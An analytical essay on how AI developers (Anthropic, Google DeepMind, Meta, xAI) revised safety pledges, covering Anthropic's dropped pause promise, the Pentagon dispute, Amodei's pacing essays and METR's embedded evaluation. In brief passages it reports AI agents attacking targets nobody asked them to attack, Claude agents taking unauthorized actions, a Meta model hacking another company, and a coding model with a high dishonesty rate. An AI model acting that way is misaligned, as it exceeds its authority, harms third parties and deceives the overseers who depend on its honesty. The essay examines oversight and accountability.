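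Karnofsky and Anthropic also disagree about what prompted the change. Anthropic cites ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company can't meet alone. Karnofsky says the political climate was not new and that he mainly wanted to fix a bad design. Both accounts can be sincere, as he maintains, but they would justify different policies. Anthropic should restore the promise when the political climate improves if politics was the problem, but should never restore it if the design was bad.

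### What outsiders had been told

Critics were angrier about Anthropic's past assurances than about the new text. One had asked Anthropic employees whether the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He said they told him more than a dozen times, in almost every such conversation, that the RSP was an explicit, binding commitment and that he should hold the company to it. None of them, he said, told him it depended on other companies doing the same.

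Others said that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous. If so, the promise helped the company recruit skilled researchers, who are scarce, and many of those who worry about AI will work only for a developer they trust. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. He is right to ask, but private conversations leave few records, and Anthropic could find out more easily than its critics by asking its staff what they had told recruits.

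The critics' best point is that Anthropic already had OpenAI and Google as rivals in 2023, and its own footnote shows that it foresaw the temptation to excuse its models by pointing at theirs. The one change Anthropic can point to since then is political. Karnofsky notes that the first RSP appeared when hopes for regulation were near their peak, shortly before a British summit on AI safety and a US executive order, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. That change is real, but it suggests that the original promise depended on regulation arriving, and Anthropic did not explain this to the people relying on the promise.

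If companies can't manage the danger alone, Anthropic has a strong reason to say so prominently. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but the sentence is deep in a long post. Williams and Freund likewise think Anthropic lobbied less for stronger rules than its own reasoning called for. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and several rivals have weakened their own pause promises.

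Williams and Freund nonetheless came to see the change more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they thought little was lost when it admitted this. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly, and they considered dropping it openly the best option.

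Anthropic could also have kept a duty to pause and let the trust, advised by outside experts, decide when competition justified an exception. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Either promise would have been easy to make and to check.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Karnofsky would answer that the thresholds never provided such a moment, since the evidence was always ambiguous. But they did force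 Anthropic to act on such evidence in May 2025.

### Can Anthropic break a policy it was free to change?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and it followed its own procedure when it did so in February. As far as outsiders know, it also never trained a model that the old rules forbade and then changed the rules to excuse it. On this view, it broke no commitment. An Anthropic researcher made a similar distinction after critics quoted his earlier defence of the policy. He said he had been right that the text made clear when the company would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question.

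The opposing view is that a promise a company can cancel whenever it likes is not a commitment. On that view, the honest description in 2023 would have been "this is what we currently intend". Karnofsky objects that "whenever it likes" is an exaggeration, because the change took a year of hard work. But the obstacles were all inside Anthropic, and the recruits, customers and governments that had relied on the promise had no say in the change.

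Both sides are partly right because Anthropic made two kinds of statement. It published a written rule about what would happen if safeguards fell behind, and it revised that rule openly. Employees also gave assurances that the rule would hold. If the critic's account of those conversations is accurate, Anthropic did not keep those assurances, and the revision clause does not excuse this, because the assurances were about how the company would use that clause. Readers of version 1.0 also had reason to expect the rule to hold, because Anthropic wrote there that it expected most updates to be "incremental", and removing the central promise was a larger change than that.

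Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. That would be sensible for an internal engineering standard. But a safety commitment is also meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do when its interests change, and it can't do that if the company reconsiders the merits each time.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding two uses that its contracts had never allowed: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

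Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar military contractors from using its products in their defence work. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently and offered to help with research. This was a narrower position than many supporters assumed.

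On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said included similar limits. Anthropic's chief financial officer later told a court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

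Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different statutes. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. As of that ruling, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but remained shut out of defence contracts.

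### Holding one line and dropping another

A company that cared only about revenue would have signed, particularly when the government was threatening far more business than the contract was worth. The refusal therefore counts against the simplest explanation of the RSP change, that Anthropic's leaders abandon any principle once it becomes expensive.

But a pause would have been a different kind of sacrifice from refusing the Pentagon. The refusal meant losing customers while Anthropic went on training better models. It also won the company admirers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend. A pause would have meant falling behind OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's whole strategy depends on staying at the frontier. So the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a principle, but very little evidence that they would let competitors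 get ahead.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. The reasoning Anthropic used to drop the pause would perhaps have supported signing too, because if Anthropic refused, a less careful company could take the work and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the military used AI. Amodei refused anyway. He evidently thought there were some things Anthropic should not do, even if someone else would.

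Anthropic could coherently reply that a pause is different because its purpose is to reduce the total risk to the world, which it fails to do if it only lets a careless rival take the lead. Yet in 2023 Anthropic treated building dangerous models much as Amodei treated mass surveillance in 2026, as something to refuse whatever its rivals did. Building a system that its own staff believe could cause a catastrophe is at least as serious as letting the military use Claude to watch Americans, and it is hard to see why only the first should depend on what competitors do.

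## Dario Amodei's call to slow down, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies were improving their models faster than they could make them safe. In a second essay, published on November 30, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

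A move towards caution needs the same checks as a move away from it. A chief executive can win goodwill by promising to slow down even if the company gives up nothing, and people who have wanted a slowdown for years may not read the terms closely.

### From transparency to pacing

Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense" then, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks another year or two would be useful now.

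This is a coherent reason for changing his mind, but it fits awkwardly with Anthropic's history. In September 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. That promise concerned future models, so it was consistent with his view that an immediate pause was pointless. But if extra time becomes more useful as models improve, the promise was becoming more valuable when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

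Until 2026 Amodei had mainly supported transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the proposal would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He said the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had put the danger beyond doubt. He accepted that tougher measures might become necessary but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

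Anthropic had already raised the idea of a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in a June 4 post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that in July, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

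Amodei gave two reasons for the September call. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

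His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives an outside team continuing, employee-like access, so that others can verify what it does.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

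In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting evaluators in. The other two steps were requests to rivals and governments, which Amodei could withdraw without breaking a promise. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training, and Anthropic did not promise to slow down by any particular amount.

### The order of events

In early June, Anthropic warned about AI improving itself, and Amodei asked for a government power to block models that same month. The Hugging Face incident became public in July, so his first reason for slowing down came before the public alarm. An opportunist would probably have waited for that alarm. The timing is better evidence of sincerity than Sam Altman's support for embedded evaluators, which followed Anthropic's announcement.

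The researcher Coxon resigned and testified in September. That could have added to the pressure on Amodei, but it can't have started his change of mind, because he had signed the pacing statement in July.

Anthropic had also slowed some work before the essay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had disclosed three incidents in July involving its own agents. Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended some of the riskier training exercises for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions made one at a time.

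### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

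The commitment was a smaller step than it sounded, because METR staff had started working at Anthropic a month before the essay. They were there from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, examined internal data and took no payment.

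METR's work provides a check on Amodei's first reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

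These results broadly support Amodei and make Anthropic's earlier public account look too reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers of the public version would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

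METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amendment to its S-1, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny helped prompt the disclosure, though Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

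Crossing this kind of threshold has few automatic consequences. The two promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concern models that can compress two years of AI progress into one, which is close to the rate METR measured. But neither promise applies in a close race with a less careful rival, so management could probably still decide whether to slow down.

### The redactions

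METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it is consistent with the call to slow down, since publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up every developer. But the information is also valuable to Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

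METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

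Gyges is right about the lack of power. His doubts about METR's independence look weaker since November, when METR published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. Friends can criticise one another in public, though they may be slower to suspect deliberate deception. A second evaluator without those ties would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

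### What Anthropic did by the end of November

In September, Anthropic had firmly promised only the evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described other steps the company had taken, which Amodei hoped "to formalize over time".

| Step | Can outsiders check it? | What it cost | Can Anthropic reverse it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for METR | Mostly, through METR's reports | Staff time and some embarrassment | Yes, but it has told the White House it will work with an outside evaluator |
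| Pretraining delayed from November to January or later | Only with inside access | At least six weeks on the next model, partly recoverable | Yes |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Partly, from release dates | Some late launches | Yes |
| More than 100 further technical staff moved to safety and security | Only roughly, from what staff say | Scarce researchers, including senior ones | Yes |
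| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research | Only with inside access | Probably little | Yes |

Investors could not have stopped Amodei from slowing down, because the founders can outvote them. That voting control would make it almost as easy for him to speed up again as it was to slow down.

**The pretraining delay** is the most important of the new steps. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model because it first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra had held back one product without slowing work on later ones, whereas Anthropic delayed its next generation of models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also postponed the release of the first Claude, by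 about six months, because it was unsure of the model's safety.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But Amodei conceded in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic can also use chips freed by the delay for other work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have expected a heavy loss.

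A sceptic can also ask whether there was any delay. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause, which is plausible because many employees must know when the training run was due to start. METR could settle the matter by confirming that Anthropic had scheduled the run for November, which would reveal no technical secrets.

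Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and that some launches slipped. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the pause must have ended before then, begun afterwards or excluded those models. Anthropic also limited the full internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing. This limit matters more for recursive self-improvement than the pause on releases does, because a company can use a model for research without selling it.

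**Moving the staff** is probably the hardest step to fake, because the people moved know whether their jobs have really changed and could say so if they hadn't. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its core capabilities teams to safety and security, and was now moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Amodei also reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but this figure means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

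### Fourteen days

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might lengthen. He proposed that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

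Even this calculation overstates the slowdown, in Anthropic's favor. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, but Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that all progress stops. If the new model made research 10% faster than the old one (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would set research back by 1.4 days, and six waits by a little over eight. Amodei's 90-day version would set it back by only nine days per model. A wait of this kind slows research significantly only if each model is much more useful than the last.

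The wait may still be useful as a safety check. It gives Anthropic two weeks to test whether a new model is deceptive before that model helps write the training code for its successor. For that purpose, the quality of the tests matters as much as the length of the wait.

Häggström's deeper objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that AI can be built safely and that a pause would let authoritarian states build it first, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this reasoning with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

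That argument depends almost entirely on the 20-point difference, and Anthropic is poorly placed to estimate it because every company would like to think itself the careful one. It also leaves out the possibility that a leading company's decision to stop would persuade governments or rivals to act. Even if it is a good reason not to stop, it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. The company had just accepted a delay of at least 42 days for its next model, so it could presumably have tried a longer wait at least once.

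### Conscience, profit and the share sale

Five days after the September essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to the person making the proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, had barely managed two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares. He argued that the public should not count on an executive in that position to keep his interests in line with his conscience, and should stop entrusting him with so much power.

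Amodei takes nearly the opposite view of what Anthropic is for. He thinks a successful company can make responsible behaviour profitable, and calls this the "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's promise of evaluator access, which followed Anthropic's within hours or days, is a good example of the Race to the Top. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence also encourages others to race there.

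Karpf and Amodei are closer on the practical question than they seem. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei's November proposals for a federal law cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. If Congress passed strong versions of these, his sincerity would matter much less.

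A more cynical charge is that he was frightening people to sell shares. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet also advertises how powerful the technology is, and Anthropic filed its S-1 six weeks after the essay. But he had been raising the same dangers for months, and METR's findings support his claim about speed. Anthropic also played down the danger in the S-1, the one document written for buyers, where alarm should have been prominent if it were the sales pitch.

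The second essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. News of a delay could hardly have helped the sale, so the date counts against the idea that Amodei slowed down to impress investors. But he wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay. The training run was due in November, so the decision may well have come before the sale, in which case buyers would have wanted to know about it.

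### The draft bill

While Amodei was calling for strong laws, Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls the bill a bad joke and quotes Politico's October 16 account of it. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

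The draft looks like a retreat from what Amodei proposed in June. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed "unacceptable risks", but under the draft, a regulator would have to show that a disaster was imminent. With a new kind of model, the evidence may not be that clear until after release. In the draft's defence, Amodei also asked in June for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, and a precise threshold provides some. The draft's wording also resembles existing Californian law.

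A leaked draft reportedly went further and would have overridden state laws on AI. Amodei reportedly responded that this went too far and that he had not read the draft. If so, the company's lobbyists were working against a position he had held publicly since 2025, when he opposed an attempt to block state regulation without a federal law to replace it. It seems he should have read the draft, since he calls the subject urgent.

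Amodei's published position is now fairly clear. In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also said that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability for the harm they cause. The words "primarily" and "most" would still allow Anthropic to support some federal limits on state laws. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and the text that Anthropic's lobbyists support then will show how far the company means to go in limiting the states.

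## Google, Meta and xAI: changed positions without a special safety structure

No trust or nonprofit has authority over the management of Google, Meta or xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes in Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Other shareholders can complain about a change of safety policy, but they can't outvote these founders. All three companies have changed their position on at least one safety issue, so they offer a rough comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic.

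### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Before the sale, according to 9to5Google, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be members.

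On paper, this power was stronger than that of Anthropic's trustees, who choose directors but don't control any model. But it would begin only once AGI existed, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Google could delay the board's power by maintaining that each new model fell short. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders also couldn't tell whether Google was honouring it.

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they feared leaving powerful AI under the control of a single company. Google called off the talks, as Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reported.

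Google had little reason to agree to a separate structure for DeepMind, because it already owned the company. The founders' best chance to demand one was before they sold DeepMind. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control in 2025 largely because two attorneys general intervened, but no official had that kind of power over a Google subsidiary.

DeepMind's remaining independence therefore depended heavily on custom and on Hassabis's standing. In August 2026 he stepped aside as chief executive to concentrate on science. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that DeepMind had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Several engineers told Fortune (2026) they feared that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this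 and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and published AI principles, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. The principles listed four applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law. Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the list was still online on January 30 of that year.

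Google removed the language on weapons from its AI principles on February 4. When asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post published that day, which Hassabis had co-written. The post argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

That is a reason to work with democratic governments, including their armed forces, but a poor reason to drop the promise on international law, since a democracy that obeys the law doesn't need a supplier willing to help break it. Google could have kept that promise and dropped only the one on weapons. The timing also invites suspicion. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came just weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. That doesn't prove Google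 wanted to please the new president, but it is hard to find a discovery about AI that explains the timing as well.

Google revised the pledge openly, and nobody has shown that the company broke it while it was in force. Either the directors or Page and Brin could have refused the change, but there is no sign that any of them tried. Google kept the new language despite objections. EPIC, a privacy group, said it was vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance. Parul Koul, who leads a union of Alphabet workers, told reporters that employees had long felt the company "should not be in the business of war", according to AlterNet.

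Staff had more success in 2018, perhaps because Google needed engineers to carry out the Maven contract. Those engineers could refuse the work, whereas removing a passage from a web page takes almost no labour. Workers regain that leverage only when the company signs a new contract, and even then they may not win. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind, says he tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the Pentagon use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

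### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the report.

The campaign group PauseAI says the first safety report appeared almost a month after the public got access. It considers the delay a violation of the spirit of the pledge that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. It also accuses Google of explicitly violating the pledge by not stating, even when reporters asked, whether governments had taken part in the testing. On April 28 Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not say who they were.

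That August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked for a definite timetable for future reports. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. But it confirmed that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. Testing after release can still lead the company to fix a model, but it can't inform the decision to release it.

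The legislators' letter had no legal force, but it led Google to defend itself publicly and, after its earlier silence, to give some information about the institute.

By early 2026 Google's timing had improved. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro that February with its own model card. But a week earlier it had shipped an updated version of "Deep Think", a mode for harder problems, without publishing new risk tests. Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, points out that Google promises in its frontier safety framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and that the update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

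Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced only a week later. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If Google did run the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but outsiders couldn't verify that it ran them. If Gallagher is right, Google's first answer was misleading.

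### Meta and openly released models

Meta's case concerns open weights. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and may be able to remove its safeguards. The company can't recall the copies if it later finds a danger.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an argument for releasing models openly. As quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, he wrote that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let society use AI "more evenly and safely". He also had business reasons. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI* reports that he resented building on a platform Apple controls and thought Meta's models had to stay open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

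A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to retreat from open source. Meta then turned to proprietary models that it could charge people to use, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

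In August 2026 Zuckerberg partly returned to open-source AI. In a new essay, he warned against letting a few people, companies or governments control superintelligence, according to Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Alongside the essay, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and promised to release a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, which it did on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on a high-end desktop computer. Meta did not release the weights of a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark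 Open*.

Zuckerberg probably did not break a safety promise, because he never clearly made one. The 2024 letter argued for a strategy. "Generation after generation" described what Meta needed to do to win the market, but did not commit the company to publishing its best model each time. Developers who built products on Meta's open models had some reason to feel misled, but their complaint is about business, and they could switch to another open model.

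The 2025 statement about being careful is closer to a safety commitment. Meta's releases are consistent with it, but almost any releases would have been. A cautious company would withhold its strongest model, but so would a company that gives away its second-best product to attract developers and charges for the best one. Meta could show which kind of company it is by publishing the test results that would lead it to keep a model closed. If Muse Wonder failed such a test, safety was at least part of the reason Meta kept it closed.

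According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg promised in an essay that Meta's "independent board" would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company, so he had an obvious reason to offer reassurance. The value of the board's new power depends on who appoints its members, whether they can stop a release that fails the criteria, and whether Zuckerberg can take the power away. If the board refused a release early on and he accepted the decision, that would be good evidence on all three points.

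### Musk's pause letter and xAI's lost status

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He founded xAI the same year, and in November it began offering its chatbot, Grok, to users of his social network, X.

Musk did not break a promise by doing this. The letter called for everyone to stop together, and he never said he would stay out of the field if they didn't. But a pause at the leading labs would have helped a newcomer catch up, so he may have had a self-interested reason to sign. Against that, he had been warning about AI for years before he had a company that could benefit from a pause.

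Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada's reporting duties were stricter than Delaware's. An outsider had to assess each year whether the company was having a positive impact on society, and xAI had to publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records. xAI did not announce the change, and the public learned of it only in 2025, after a legal advocacy group found the filings. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI.

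xAI gave up its public benefit status, and with it its legal duty to serve the public, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. The public probably lost little, because benefit status is such a weak constraint. But for the same reason, keeping the status would have burdened Musk little, and xAI has given no public reason for dropping it.

### A safety limit that xAI broke, then removed

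xAI published an eight-page draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by May 10. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing the Midas Project. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came on August 20. It was better than most in that it set numerical limits a model had to meet before release. One limit was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test in which researchers ask a model a question neutrally, then pressure it to lie and compare the answers. This limit was undemanding, but anyone could check whether a model met it.

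About a week later, xAI broke this promise, without first revising the text, by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The framework contains no such exception. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because people let such models act on their own. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

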